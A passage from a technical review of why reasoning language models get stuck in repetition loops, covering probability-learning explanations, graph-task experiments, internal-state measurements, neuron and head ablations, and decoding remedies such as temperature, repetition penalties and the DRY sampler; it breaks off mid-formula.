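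Pipis and colleagues attribute the student's behaviour to errors in learning, meaning differences between the probabilities in the training text and the ones the model learned. They distinguish two kinds of action in a chain of thought, each a short run of tokens that carries out one logical step. A progress-making action, such as writing the next line of a proof, moves the reasoning towards the answer. A cyclic action, such as restating the problem, returns it to something already covered.

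Suppose at some point the teacher usually makes progress and sometimes restates a fact. The right next step depends on the details of the problem, and the student may not be able to distinguish it from several other plausible steps. Restating a fact is easy to learn because it only requires copying from the context. The paper's Proposition 3.1 gives what the student should learn in an extreme version of this case.

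There are n equally common sets of contexts. In set i, the training text continues with a hard action aᵢ with probability 1 − p, and with an easy action a₀ with probability p. The easy action is the same in every context, while each set has its own hard action. The learner can't tell the contexts apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. If it gives probability q₀ to the easy action and qᵢ to each hard action, its average training loss is

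L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p) / n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the loss is smallest when q₀ = p and every qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. The learner matches the frequency of the easy action but divides the remaining probability evenly among n hard actions, only one of which is right in any given context. This even split minimizes the loss given what the learner can distinguish, so it isn't a failure of the training procedure.

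With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student gives each hard action a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 and the easy action 0.30, so greedy decoding would always choose the easy action. Greedy decoding from the teacher's probabilities would always make progress, because 0.7 is more than 0.3. At p = 0.3, it takes only three indistinguishable hard actions to make the easy action the student's most likely choice.

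At temperature 1, the student still picks the easy action only 30% of the time, as often as the teacher does. Lower temperatures favour the single most probable option, so the student and teacher diverge. Applying the temperature formula to these probabilities gives the following shares for the easy action.

| Temperature | Learner that can't tell five hard actions apart | Learner that knows the right action |
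|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 1% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |

Choosing the easy action once does little harm. If the action is cyclic, however, it leads to a loop, because the model returns to the same decision with nearly the same probabilities and greedy decoding makes the same choice again. Pipis and colleagues call this pattern risk aversion, but the proposition involves no attitude to risk. It follows from training to maximise likelihood, whatever the network's design.

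How well the proposition describes a real chain of thought is less certain. The log-probability of a step is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training on tokens also trains the probabilities of whole steps, and the proposition applies to those. Greedy decoding, however, compares one token at a time. If five possible next steps all begin with "So", their probabilities add together for that word, and the decoder could choose it even though each of the five steps is less likely than a restatement. It is hard to measure how often real models face a choice like the one in the proposition, because nobody knows the true probabilities behind a teacher's text.

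### A test with known probabilities

To get around this, Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a task whose probabilities they set themselves. They adapted it from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), who had shown that Transformers struggle to find a path in a star graph. A star graph has several separate paths leading out from a central node, the root. The model gets a shuffled list of the connections and the name of a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path from the root to the goal.

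The only difficult decision is at the root, where the model has to choose among all the spokes and can find the right one by tracing the path back from the goal. After that, each node has a single outgoing connection, which the model can look up in the list. Models learn these easy lookups early in training, and then have very little from which to learn the choice at the root. Later work by Hu and colleagues (2025) showed that once the lookups are learned, finding the solution is as hard as learning parity, the task of telling whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Researchers believe parity is hard to learn through gradual adjustment. Training doesn't find the solution, even though the network is large enough to represent it.

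Pipis and colleagues added a start node that leads only to the root, and replaced the direct path in the training text with a random walk. At each node, the walk moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The jump represents backtracking or restating. They trained a 12-layer Transformer with about 85 million parameters on 2 million of these walks and tested it on new graphs with new labels. Both the hard and the easier graph have five spokes, with four steps per spoke in the hard one and two in the easier one.

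A model that had learned the probabilities perfectly would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding. On the hard graph, the trained model instead bounced between the start and the root, as the proposition predicts. Loops form where jumping back is easy to learn and the model can't pick the correct way forward. The start node also allows a jump back with probability 0.3, but the model doesn't get stuck there because the only way forward is easy to learn and keeps its full probability of 0.7.

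In some runs the model eventually stopped bouncing and followed a spoke to the end. A Transformer's prediction depends on the whole walk, not just the current node, so its probabilities can shift as the bouncing continues. But the spoke it picked was essentially arbitrary. Greedy accuracy on the hard graph was as low as 5.48%, below the 20% that a random choice of spoke would give.

Sampling shortened the loops but raised accuracy only to chance level. At temperature 0.2, the model still went back from the root to the start about six times per walk, and its accuracy was 19.83%. The training walks never went down a wrong spoke, so the model had seen no example of backing out of one and trying another. When the researchers changed the training walks to take a wrong spoke with probability 0.2 at the root, accuracy rose with temperature, as it does in many reasoning models. Randomness seems to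 help only if the model has learned to recover from a wrong choice.

On the easier graph, the same model reached the goal almost every time. Pipis and colleagues trained two smaller networks on this graph to test whether a lack of capacity could also produce loops.

| Network | Parameters | Returns from root to start, greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 85 million | 0 |
| 2 layers | 14.2 million | 10.35 |
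| 1 layer | 7.1 million | 52.96 |

All three networks learned from the same kind of data with the same settings, so the difference comes from their size. This is the best evidence for why small reasoning models loop more than larger ones in the same family, although a graph task with one hard decision is very different from competition mathematics. The proposition predicts that the jump back keeps its probability of 0.3, but the small networks gave it more. Averaged over all visits to the root, its probability was 0.472 in the two-layer network and 0.745 in the one-layer network, compared with 0.286 in the largest. Those averages give long loops more weight, but the small networks still gave the jump too much probability when each walk counted equally. The researchers suspect that a common, simple action gets too much probability when a network can't learn the alternative, but they leave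 the cause open.

The explanation requires both steps that are hard to learn and cyclic steps in the training text, and the training text of instruction-tuned models contains few cyclic steps. The explanation might also apply to reinforcement learning, because training a model on its own successful attempts resembles distillation from a better version of itself, which still leaves a gap between what it imitates and what it can learn. In the limited comparison available, Phi-4-reasoning loops at nearly the same rate as Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which adds a light round of reinforcement learning.

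### Returning to the same mistake

In the first loop in the digit problem, the model kept starting a new attempt and making the same error. Risk aversion doesn't describe this very well, because the model wasn't restating an easy fact to avoid a difficult step. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this kind of loop in a version of the graph task that contains no hard decision.

In this version, the walk picks a spoke at random every time it reaches the root. If the spoke ends at the goal, the walk stops. Otherwise, it returns to the start and tries again. The correct probability for each of the five spokes is always 0.2, so there is nothing to work out. A trained model only approximates these probabilities, so it may give one spoke slightly more than 0.2 and another slightly less. Greedy decoding then takes the spoke with the highest probability, however small its lead.

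Such small errors would be harmless if they changed from one visit to the next, because the model would try different spokes and soon reach the goal. If the errors were independent, the model would rank the same spoke first at two consecutive visits about 20% of the time. The trained model did so 80.46% of the time. Its greedy accuracy was 44.43%, although trying each spoke in turn would always succeed. Pipis and colleagues call these temporally correlated errors and regard them as a built-in tendency of Transformers.

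These figures come from the current version of the paper, which corrects an error in the padding (filler tokens that bring sequences to the same length). The effect is weaker after the correction but still present. An earlier version reported that the top choice was the same at 96.7% of consecutive visits and that greedy accuracy was near chance.

The correction also changed the outcome of a test in which the training walks favour new spokes. After a spoke has appeared once in a walk, its probability at later visits drops by a fixed margin, and the spokes not yet tried share the difference. With a margin of 0.1, an already tried spoke falls from 0.20 to 0.10 at the next visit, while the other four rise to 0.225. In the earlier version, the model trained on these walks still had the same top choice at 61.6% of consecutive visits, which made the tendency to repeat look very hard to remove.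 In the corrected version, the model never returns to a spoke under greedy decoding and always reaches the goal. A modest preference for new options in the training text is therefore enough to prevent this kind of loop, at least in the graph task.

The options in a real chain of thought aren't equally good, and in the digit problem the teacher almost always corrected the mistake that the student kept repeating. Another experiment comes closer to this by combining a hard decision with repeated attempts. The graph has ten spokes. The training walk picks the correct one with probability 0.5 and four of the nine wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. Under greedy decoding, a perfect model would go straight to the goal, but the trained model went down the spoke it chose most often 16.89 times on average and reached the goal in only 15.0% of walks. At temperature 1, it reached the goal in 79.8%.

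Pipis and colleagues suggest that the model may repeat a wrong choice because it can recognise that choice from the history. At first it can't tell the ten spokes apart. Once the walk has gone down a wrong spoke and come back, the model can identify that spoke and learn its true probability of 0.125. The other nine are still indistinguishable and share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so the spoke that just failed becomes the most probable single choice. A student model might likewise return to a faulty argument because it is the only candidate it can recognise from the context. This explanation fits the finding that the top choice stayed the same at 94.58% of consecutive visits, but the researchers offer it only as a possibility and haven't shown that the network computes anything like it.

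### Impasses and reflection

*Circular Reasoning* examines what real traces have in common shortly before they start to loop, mainly in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. It attributes statement loops to an impasse, in which the model can't find a solution but tries again instead of stopping. Qwen3-32B reached such an impasse on the truth-teller puzzle after it rejected a correct result and had nothing else to try.

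As a model's reasoning begins to go in circles, more and more sentences start with words such as "Wait", "But", "Maybe" and "Alternatively". The researchers found semantic loops by grouping similar sentences, and the groups that recurred consisted largely of doubts and fresh starts, such as "Wait, maybe I misread the problem."

To measure the change, the researchers compared 50 looping responses with 50 that didn't loop. They listed words that often start a sentence where a model is uncertain about what comes next. These words were most frequent just before the verbatim repetition, when the share of the model's attention going to earlier instances of them also peaked. Both measures were lower earlier in the same traces, in traces without loops, and after the loop had settled. Fifty responses from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, also contained fewer of the words.

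*Circular Reasoning* concludes that attention to these words drives the model into the loop, but the comparison shows only that the words and the loops occur together, with the words first. Being stuck could make a model both write "Wait" more often and repeat itself, even if the word contributes nothing to the loop. An experiment could test whether the words cause loops by blocking them when the model is stuck, or by inserting them into a trace that is going well, and then counting the loops.

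The surge also doesn't reliably predict a loop. The researchers built a detector for the associated shift in the model's internal activity. Depending on the model, it went off before 64% to 76% of statement loops, but also in 24% to 34% of traces that never looped. Many traces apparently pass through a similar state and recover.

This account fits well with the hard-step mechanism of Pipis and colleagues. A model that can't identify the right next step spreads its probability over several candidates, which raises its uncertainty. In the example with p = 0.3 and n = 5, the entropy of the choice is 2.51 bits, compared with 0.88 bits for a learner that knows the right step. An impasse should therefore show up as high uncertainty, with an easy restart as the single most likely option. "Wait" is a common way to begin a restart, so on this reading it marks the point where the model takes the easy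 option but doesn't cause that choice. Nobody has yet measured both effects in the same traces, so the match between the two accounts remains a plausible interpretation.

According to *Circular Reasoning*, numerical loops start differently, with repetition that the task itself produces. A square root may have a long run of zeros in its decimals, and a division eventually reaches digits that recur. As the model correctly writes out these digits, they fill the recent context, and the model keeps repeating them after it should have stopped. These loops don't require an impasse or self-doubt, which would explain why base and instruction-tuned models produce them too.

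The evidence here is a set of example traces and the presence of such loops in every type of model, with no controlled comparison. One of the paper's own cases doesn't fit the explanation neatly. The decimals of 1/193 repeat only after 192 digits, but gpt-oss-20b got stuck on a much shorter string when it did the division. That pattern can't have come from the correct digits, so the model must have made an error first. A direct test would compare divisions of the same length whose decimals repeat after few digits with ones whose decimals repeat after many. If repeated digits in the recent context trigger loops, the short cycles should cause more of them.

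### The token that opens a loop

Liquid AI collected around 20,000 loops from an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B by running it at low temperature on prompts chosen to provoke them. The loops most often opened with a grammatical article. By contrast, the title of Pipis and colleagues' paper, which repeats "Wait" three times, suggests that loops typically open with that word.

| Token | Share of loops it opened |
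|---|---|
| the | 11.39% |
| So | 4.51% |
| Alternatively | 3.22% |
| Wait | 2.56% |
| But | 2.46% |

Only about 24% of the loops began with one of these five tokens. The four words that signal a conclusion or a change of direction together account for 12.75%, slightly more than "the" alone.

The meaning of the counts depends on how Liquid AI locates the opening of a loop. Its program finds a repeated passage and takes the first token of the second copy, which may come long after the reasoning stopped making progress. If a semantic loop comes first, as *Circular Reasoning* reports, this token marks the change from repeating an idea to repeating its wording. The repeated passage can also begin in the middle of a sentence. In the word problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly wrote "so the word is the two letters in order", and a small difference in the words before it could make the repeat begin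 at "the" instead of "so".

The counts also lack a baseline. "The" is one of the most frequent words in English, so it would open many loops even if loops began at random positions. "Wait" is much rarer in most text, so a share of 2.56% could mean that it opens loops far more often than expected from its frequency. Checking this would require dividing each count by how often the model writes the token overall. Without that, the table can't show that either word makes a loop more likely, and it doesn't contradict the surge of reflective words that *Circular Reasoning* found over a longer stretch before the repetition.

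Liquid AI attributes loops to uncertainty combined with what it calls overtrained tokens, which training has made too probable in general. When the model is stuck, it defaults to these tokens, and they restart the same line of reasoning. Liquid AI trained the model to prefer other tokens at the exact positions where loops had started, and loops became much rarer, so the choice of token at those positions matters. But it also reports that new loops can then start at other tokens. That would make sense if the tokens are only where a loop becomes visible and the difficulty that leads to it remains.

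### Loops after the answer

Difficult reasoning may not explain every loop, because the two Phi-4 reasoning models often looped while stating an answer they had already found. Pipis and colleagues point out that the Phi-4 models learned from text written by OpenAI's o3-mini, while the other models in their study learned from DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen models. The source of the training text might therefore affect where loops begin, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether it does.

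The final loop in the digit problem looks similar. OpenThinker3-1.5B had found all three sums and needed only to count them and move on. Neither case rules out the hard-step mechanism, because a step can be hard to learn without being hard to carry out. To end a check, or to close the chain of thought and write the answer, the model must detect that it has done enough, and the wording of the last few sentences may not make that obvious. The model can always announce the answer again, and an earlier announcement is easy to copy. Researchers could check this in Phi-4-reasoning with the same-prefix test, by cutting its traces just after the answer appears and comparing the probability of ending the chain of thought with the probability of another announcement.

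## Finding what keeps a loop going

A hard step can send a model back to something it has already written. In real traces, its chance of getting out then shrinks as the loop continues. The hard step alone doesn't explain this, because it would leave that chance about the same in every round. Pipis and colleagues recorded the probability of the most likely next token at every step of the two AIME traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B. These probabilities looked fairly normal early in the final loop, but their average rose towards 1 as the loop continued. Xu and colleagues had found the same build-up in a base model after pasting copies of a sentence into its context, whereas OpenThinker3-1.5B wrote the copies itself.

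### What changes inside the model

*Circular Reasoning* reports that when R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B start to repeat their wording, the entropy of the next-token distribution drops towards zero and the largest logit (the raw score of the top token) jumps. This happens in both numerical and statement loops. In traces without a loop, the model's certainty keeps fluctuating, with no sudden shift.

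The drop is abrupt, whereas confidence in the AIME traces built up gradually. This may only be because the two studies mark the start of the loop at different points. In the word problem, the model's sentences about sorting still varied a little when the final loop began and became nearly identical only later. *Circular Reasoning* marks the start of the loop at the first repeated tokens.

The researchers also compared the hidden states of the same token, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, across successive rounds of a loop. Hidden states are the vectors that the network computes for each token at each layer. In normal text, these vectors differ from one "But" to the next because the surrounding text differs. In a loop, their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, rose to nearly 1, and the distance between them fell to almost zero. The researchers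 call this state collapse. The network repeats nearly the same computation in each round, so it produces nearly the same probabilities for the next token.

Both models attend mainly to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent ones, with little in between, so a plot of attention against position looks like a V. The first tokens act as attention sinks, which draw attention almost regardless of what they contain. In a loop, the recent tokens are all copies. *Circular Reasoning* argues that this creates a feedback loop in which attention to the latest copies makes another copy more likely, and that copy then becomes part of the recent text. Earlier reasoning that might help the model escape is in the middle of the text, where it gets little attention.

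### One looping walk in a thousand

These measurements show that confidence grows, but not why. Pipis and colleagues switched this growth on and off in their graph task. They again used the hard graph with five spokes, where a training walk moves forward with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. They trained a second model after replacing about one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only goes back and forth between the start and the root. They recorded the probability of jumping back at every visit to the root in 4,000 greedy walks.

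Without the looping walks in training, this probability stayed roughly constant or drifted down, depending on whether the training walks sometimes explored wrong spokes. Adding the looping walks made it climb towards 1 in most walks as the loop continued. It also made loops much longer under sampling. At temperature 0.2, in the version without exploration, the average number of returns per walk rose from 6.16 to 33.52, and accuracy fell from 19.83% to 9.95%.

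Such a rare pattern can have a large effect because it becomes likely once the walk already fits it. In an ordinary walk, going from the root to the start and back again has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In a looping walk it has a probability of 1. Each completed round therefore multiplies the odds that the walk is a looping one by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. A learner that knew the training probabilities exactly would make these predictions at the root:

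| Returns so far | Probability that this is a looping walk | Probability of another return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 13% | 39% |
| 4 | 42% | 60% |
| 5 | 78% | 84% |
| 6 | 94% | 96% |

These predictions are correct for walks drawn from the training data, where an ordinary walk jumps back only by chance. But with greedy decoding, the model jumps back every time because that is its most likely option, and each return then counts as evidence that the walk is a looping one.

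Self-reinforcement can come from a small amount of repetitive training text, even if the model learns that text perfectly. Pipis and colleagues suggest that language models may acquire self-reinforcement from the few documents in their training data that repeat a passage many times. Because the nodes get new labels in every graph, the model must have learned the pattern of returning rather than particular tokens. Something similar might explain why even strings of random tokens reinforce themselves in language models.

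The result also weakens the argument that repetition is too rare in training data to teach a model to loop. Only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used repeat the previous sentence, but in the graph task it was enough for 0.1% of walks to loop. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a sentence that appears twice is much weaker training for a loop than a walk that only loops. The experiment shows that rare looping examples can produce the build-up in a small network, but not that they cause it in language models.

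Pipis and colleagues call the build-up a catalyst because it strengthens loops that have already begun for another reason. They tested this in the version of the task where the walk picks a spoke at random and tries again if it fails. The effect appeared there only when 1% of the training data consisted of looping walks that each repeated a single wrong spoke. The average probability of the most visited spoke then rose from 0.209 at the first visit to 0.797 at the tenth. Walks that reached the tenth visit had started at 0.210, so the rise doesn't come from walks with a higher starting probability lasting longer.

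At temperature 0.2, however, these looping walks made loops only slightly longer, because the model often sampled a different spoke before its confidence could build. When the training walks favoured spokes not yet tried, adding looping walks had no effect, because there was no greedy loop to strengthen.

### The chance of leaving a loop

A calculation shows why sampling works better early in a loop than late. If a loop repeats a 30-token passage and the model gives each token probability p, the chance of repeating the whole passage is p³⁰, so the chance of leaving the loop during any one cycle is 1 − p³⁰. If p stays fixed, the loop lasts 1/(1 − p³⁰) cycles on average.

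| Probability of each token | Chance of leaving per cycle | Average number of cycles | Tokens, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 96% | 1 | 31 |
| 0.99 | 26% | 4 | 115 |
| 0.999 | 3% | 34 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 0.3% | 334 | 10,000 |

If the probability that each token continues the loop rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the change is barely visible on a graph, but the loop becomes about ten times as long on average. At 0.9999, the average loop would use up a third of the 30,000 tokens that Pipis and colleagues allowed for each response.

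Lower temperatures make a loop even harder to leave. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.01. At temperature 0.6, a common recommendation for reasoning models, the token's probability rises to about 0.9995. The average loop then lasts 71 cycles instead of 4. If several alternatives share the remaining 0.01, the loop lasts even longer.

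Some sampling settings can exclude every token that would end a loop. With nucleus sampling at a share of 0.95, a token with a probability of 0.99 is always chosen, as in greedy decoding. *Circular Reasoning* used shares of 0.9 or 0.95 for all its open models. This may partly explain why Qwen3-32B still fell into numerical loops on 18.00% of LoopBench problems at temperature 1, although its statement loops had almost disappeared (0.86%). Liquid AI also reports significant looping at temperature 0.67 and attributes it to token probabilities already close to 1.

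The table understates the problem if the probabilities of repeating keep rising. If the chance of leaving starts at 26% and halves with every cycle, about 56% of loops would never end, however many tokens the model had. A model that leaves a loop also may not recover, because a different word can lead back into the same passage a sentence later, since all the copies are still in the context.

Pipis and colleagues sampled new continuations of the AIME traces from the point where the final loop began, before most of the copies existed. Their counts of continuations that made progress therefore probably overstate the chance of recovery deep in a loop. Restarting the same trace after 1, 10 and 100 copies would show how quickly that chance falls.

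### Cause or by-product

The V-shaped attention can't cause loops by itself, because models show it in normal text too. *Circular Reasoning* acknowledges this and argues that the pattern does harm only once the recent text is repetitive. It found that repeated text receives more and more attention as a loop goes on, but that could be a result of the loop rather than its cause. Whatever started the repetition, nearly all the recent text now consists of copies, so attention to recent text must fall on them. The stretch of copies also gets longer with every cycle, so its total share of attention could grow even if no single copy receives more.

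State collapse may also fail to show what keeps a loop going. When a passage repeats word for word, the network receives nearly the same recent input each time, so its hidden states should become similar regardless of the cause. They might also become similar when a user asks a model to copy one line into fifty rows of a table.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to distinguish hidden states inside loops from those in normal reasoning. Accuracy was at least 95% for all twelve models tested, and usually above 98%. Hidden states clearly differ inside loops, but a classifier could succeed just by detecting that the text is repetitive. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the attention heads most focused on repeated tokens are often not the ones whose activity best helps a classifier detect repetition. The parts of a model where a loop is easiest to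 detect may therefore not be the parts that cause it.

A better test is to change something and see whether the loop ends. In one experiment, *Circular Reasoning* inserted a sentence such as "Conclude now and provide the answer" after 3 repetitions of a statement or 20 of a string of digits. Depending on the model, 58% to 82% of statement loops then led to a finished chain of thought within 4,000 tokens, as did 58% to 80% of numerical loops. A few new words were often enough to end a loop, even with the repeated text still in the context, although the paper elsewhere calls loops "nearly inescapable".

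This doesn't show that attention kept the model in the loop, because a new sentence changes the network's whole computation. Leaving the loop should also still be fairly easy after only three repetitions. The paper describes the decoding for this experiment as both random sampling and greedy, so some loops may have ended by chance.

### Switching off neurons and heads

Researchers can test a suspected part of the network more directly by disabling it. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui did this with neurons, the single units that make up the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. They studied four small pre-trained models: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and the Japanese LLM-jp-3-1.8B. For each model, they collected 1,000 texts in which it had started to repeat itself. They compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens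 before the second copy of the repeated text began with its average over the next 30.

Only a few neurons became much more active. The last layer had the most of them, and the middle of the network had a second, smaller peak. In Gemma-2B, the activity of the top four neurons kept growing as the repetition went on, much as confidence did in the AIME traces.

Hiraoka and Inui then took 100 new repetitive texts from each model and set these neurons to zero from the start of the second copy. The number of texts that repeated fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching off randomly chosen neurons had less effect. Perplexity hardly changed, so the models could still predict text about as well as before.

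When the researchers instead increased the activity of the same neurons in texts that had not repeated, more of those texts began to repeat. In one text about kitchen sink drains, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then copied sentences from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying from earlier text rather than favor particular words. Boosting random neurons also caused a good deal of repetition, though less, which suggests that disturbing a network in almost any way can make it loop.

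These interventions show that the neurons contribute to repetition. Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30% of the problem to them and leave the other 70% unexplained. That split is rough, since other parts of the network may compensate when the neurons are off. Because the researchers intervened just as the second copy began, their result shows that the neurons help repetition take hold, but it is weaker evidence about a loop that has already run for hundreds of cycles.

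Experiments on attention heads are harder to interpret. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) disabled repetition neurons and induction heads in models that had to recognise patterns in the prompt. Disabling either group reduced performance by similar amounts, but removing induction heads easily broke LLaMA-3.1-8B, which then produced defective output. In a study of loops, damage like this could be mistaken for a cure, because a model that can no longer write coherent text may also stop repeating itself.

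Which heads matter also depends on how the repetition began. *Repetitions are not all alike* compared repetition that arose naturally with repetition induced by examples in the prompt. In natural repetition, one head contributed strongly and many others contributed a little. In induced repetition, a different head contributed most, and the first head worked slightly against the repetition. Disabling one head might therefore do little to stop a natural loop, and tests that paste copies into the context may identify the wrong heads.

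*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that, to support a causal claim, removing a head should have a larger effect than removing comparable heads, on data that was not used to choose the head. The code must also disable only that head. A common shortcut fails this requirement because it changes the output of the whole attention layer, where the network has already mixed the heads together.

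The paper also recommends a continuous measure, because a simple count of successes can miss real changes. Suppose removing a head lowers the probability of each token in a loop from 0.9999 to 0.999. The model is then about ten times as likely to leave the loop at each token, but after 100 tokens about 90% of loops would still be running, compared with 99% before. A small experiment that only counted loops could easily miss this difference, while the token probabilities would show it immediately.

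*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) removed attention heads from reasoning models to study mathematical performance and found that the method of removal matters. Replacing the heads' output with an average lowered scores from about 60 to about 50 for two different groups of heads, so this method barely distinguished between them. The study did not measure loops, and there appears to be no published experiment that disables heads or neurons while a reasoning model is looping. The idea that the same parts sustain loops in a chain of thought is therefore still an inference from other models and tasks.

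## Stopping loops while a model runs and training them out

Someone whose model keeps looping can raise the temperature, penalise repeated tokens, or run a program that detects loops and stops them, all without changing the model. A developer can also train the model to loop less, which takes more work but can remove most verbatim loops. How well each remedy works is also evidence about what causes loops.

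### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature is easy to try, and it removed most loops in the AIME tests by Pipis and colleagues. But it doesn't correct errors in the probabilities that the model learned. Their graph tasks let the researchers measure the harm from leaving those errors uncorrected, because they know how a perfect learner would behave.

In the task where the walk picks spokes at random, the model's errors are small. Under greedy decoding, its walks went to their most-visited spoke 11.84 times on average. At the positive temperatures tested, that average fell to about 2.1 and accuracy rose from 44.43% to about 99%. Walks at temperature 1 averaged 29.56 steps, close to the 29.92 of a perfect learner.

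The errors are much larger on the hard graph, where the model can't tell which spoke leads to the goal. In the version whose training walks sometimes explore wrong spokes, the model needed 67.4 steps on average at temperature 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal within the token limit in 72.25% of walks, while a perfect learner nearly always would. Randomness gets the model out of the loop, but the correct spoke still has too little probability, so the model wanders. This may also be why the OpenThinker3 models write longer answers than their teacher at temperatures where none of them loops much.

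Temperature also does little once the looping tokens are almost certain. Numerical loops persisted on LoopBench even at temperature 1 in *Circular Reasoning*. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) show that nucleus sampling with a top-p threshold above one half cannot leave a loop if the looping token's probability stays at or above that threshold at every position in the repeated passage.

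Researchers pasted up to 200 copies of a sentence or structured snippet into the context of eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. When sampling was limited to the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, between 71% and 100% of the passages had no available token that would break the loop during the last ten repetitions. When sampling covered all tokens, every passage still had such a token, although often a very unlikely one.

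The order in which the temperature and nucleus share are applied also matters. Hugging Face's transformers library applies the temperature first by default, so a temperature of 0.7 leaves the looping token as the only option even when its original probability is just 0.823. By default, llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, discards the unlikely tokens first. If that removes every alternative to the looping token, raising the temperature can't bring them back. The user would have to raise the nucleus share as well, which brings back some of the unlikely tokens it was meant to exclude.

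### Penalising repeated tokens

The presence penalty lowers a token's score by a fixed amount once the token has appeared, while the frequency penalty lowers it further with every appearance. The repetition penalty divides a positive score by a fixed factor and multiplies a negative one by the same factor. Its strength therefore depends on where zero falls in the model's range of scores, even though adding the same number to every score would leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

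Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, measured how these penalties affect the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at temperature 0.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | No penalty | Repetition penalty | Presence penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.76% | 86.05% | 89.61% | 78.54% |
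| MATH-500 | 90.80% | 87.20% | 89.80% | 43.80% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.92% | 25.83% | 41.67% | 13.33% |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.43% | 49.49% | 48.48% | 36.87% |

The frequency penalty did the most damage, probably because mathematics has to reuse digits and symbols. With a penalty of 0.1 per appearance, a digit that has appeared 100 times loses 10 points from its score, which divides its odds by about 22,000. Eventually the model writes something other than the correct digit.

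Xie and colleagues conclude that all three penalties are too volatile to use, but their results for the presence penalty are better than that suggests. With it, scores fell by at most one percentage point on two benchmarks and rose on the other two. The gain on GPQA Diamond was ten of 198 questions, so it could be partly luck. But R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also repeated itself more on GPQA Diamond than on the other three benchmarks, so a penalty could help more there.

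A presence penalty often fails to end a loop because it does not grow as the text repeats. With a nucleus share of 0.9, sampling can no longer leave the loop once the looping token's probability reaches 0.9. Chen and Wang calculate that a presence penalty of 2, the highest that Doubleword suggests for its Qwen3.5 model, only raises this threshold to 0.985. After 200 copies, the median looping token had a probability above 0.998 in ten of the eleven models.

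The penalty also depends on how far back the program looks. By default, llama.cpp checks only the last 64 tokens, so if the repeated passage is longer than that, a token may have left the window by the time the loop returns to it. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) tested a much longer window on a pruned model, which has had parts of its network removed to save memory. A presence penalty of 1.5 over 20,480 tokens raised the number of solved problems from 71 to 86 and reduced the number of loops that ran to the token limit from 44 to 25. The same problems were used to choose the setting, so the gain on new problems could be smaller.

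### Penalising copied passages

The DRY sampler, which is common in programs for running models locally, penalises copied passages rather than single tokens. If the last M tokens match an earlier passage and M is at least 2, the default settings subtract 0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2) from the score of the token that came next in that passage. The penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens and about 70 for a match of ten, which is enough to rule out almost any token.

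To protect formatting, DRY doesn't let a match extend across a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Chen and Wang found that this can let loops through in structured text, such as lists and data records. If the longest stretch between two such marks is six tokens, the penalty never exceeds 4.29, however often the passage repeats. In free generation with six models, all 199 loops that persisted despite DRY had at most seven tokens between marks.

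Loops were also most common in structured text in their tests. Without DRY, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of responses to structured prompts and in none to prose prompts. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of responses to structured prompts and 7% to prose prompts.

Their solution counts how many times the same token has followed the same 24 tokens, including any punctuation. The penalty starts at 0.8 when this has happened twice before and triples with each further recurrence. Adding this penalty to DRY reduced the loops in 1,800 structured responses from 167 to 34, and none of the remaining loops ran to the token limit.

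DRY itself lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Replacing its length rule with the count kept the accuracy of ordinary sampling, and only one of the 1,800 responses ran to the limit, although the models wrote fewer new items in lists. DRY probably did worse because correct solutions often copy a long expression once or twice, and it penalizes this immediately. Such copies also cause loose rules for counting loops to fail.

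Blocking repeated wording may still leave the model stuck. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) edits a model's weights to remove verbatim loops. After this edit, models with 26 and 31 billion parameters mostly responded to difficult factual questions by correcting themselves endlessly in changing words. One response spent thousands of tokens on the title of a television episode and included the words "I am looping." A repetition penalty of 1.15 helped more responses finish but didn't eliminate the problem. The paper points out that suppressing repetition can't supply a missing fact. A program that counts only verbatim loops would record such a response as a success, although the user gets no answer.

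### Warning before a loop starts

A monitor could step in while the model is still producing varied text. *Circular Reasoning* builds one for statement loops from its classifier of hidden states. For each sentence i, it averages the hidden states of the final layer into a vector hᵢ and computes a score

xᵢ = w · hᵢ + b

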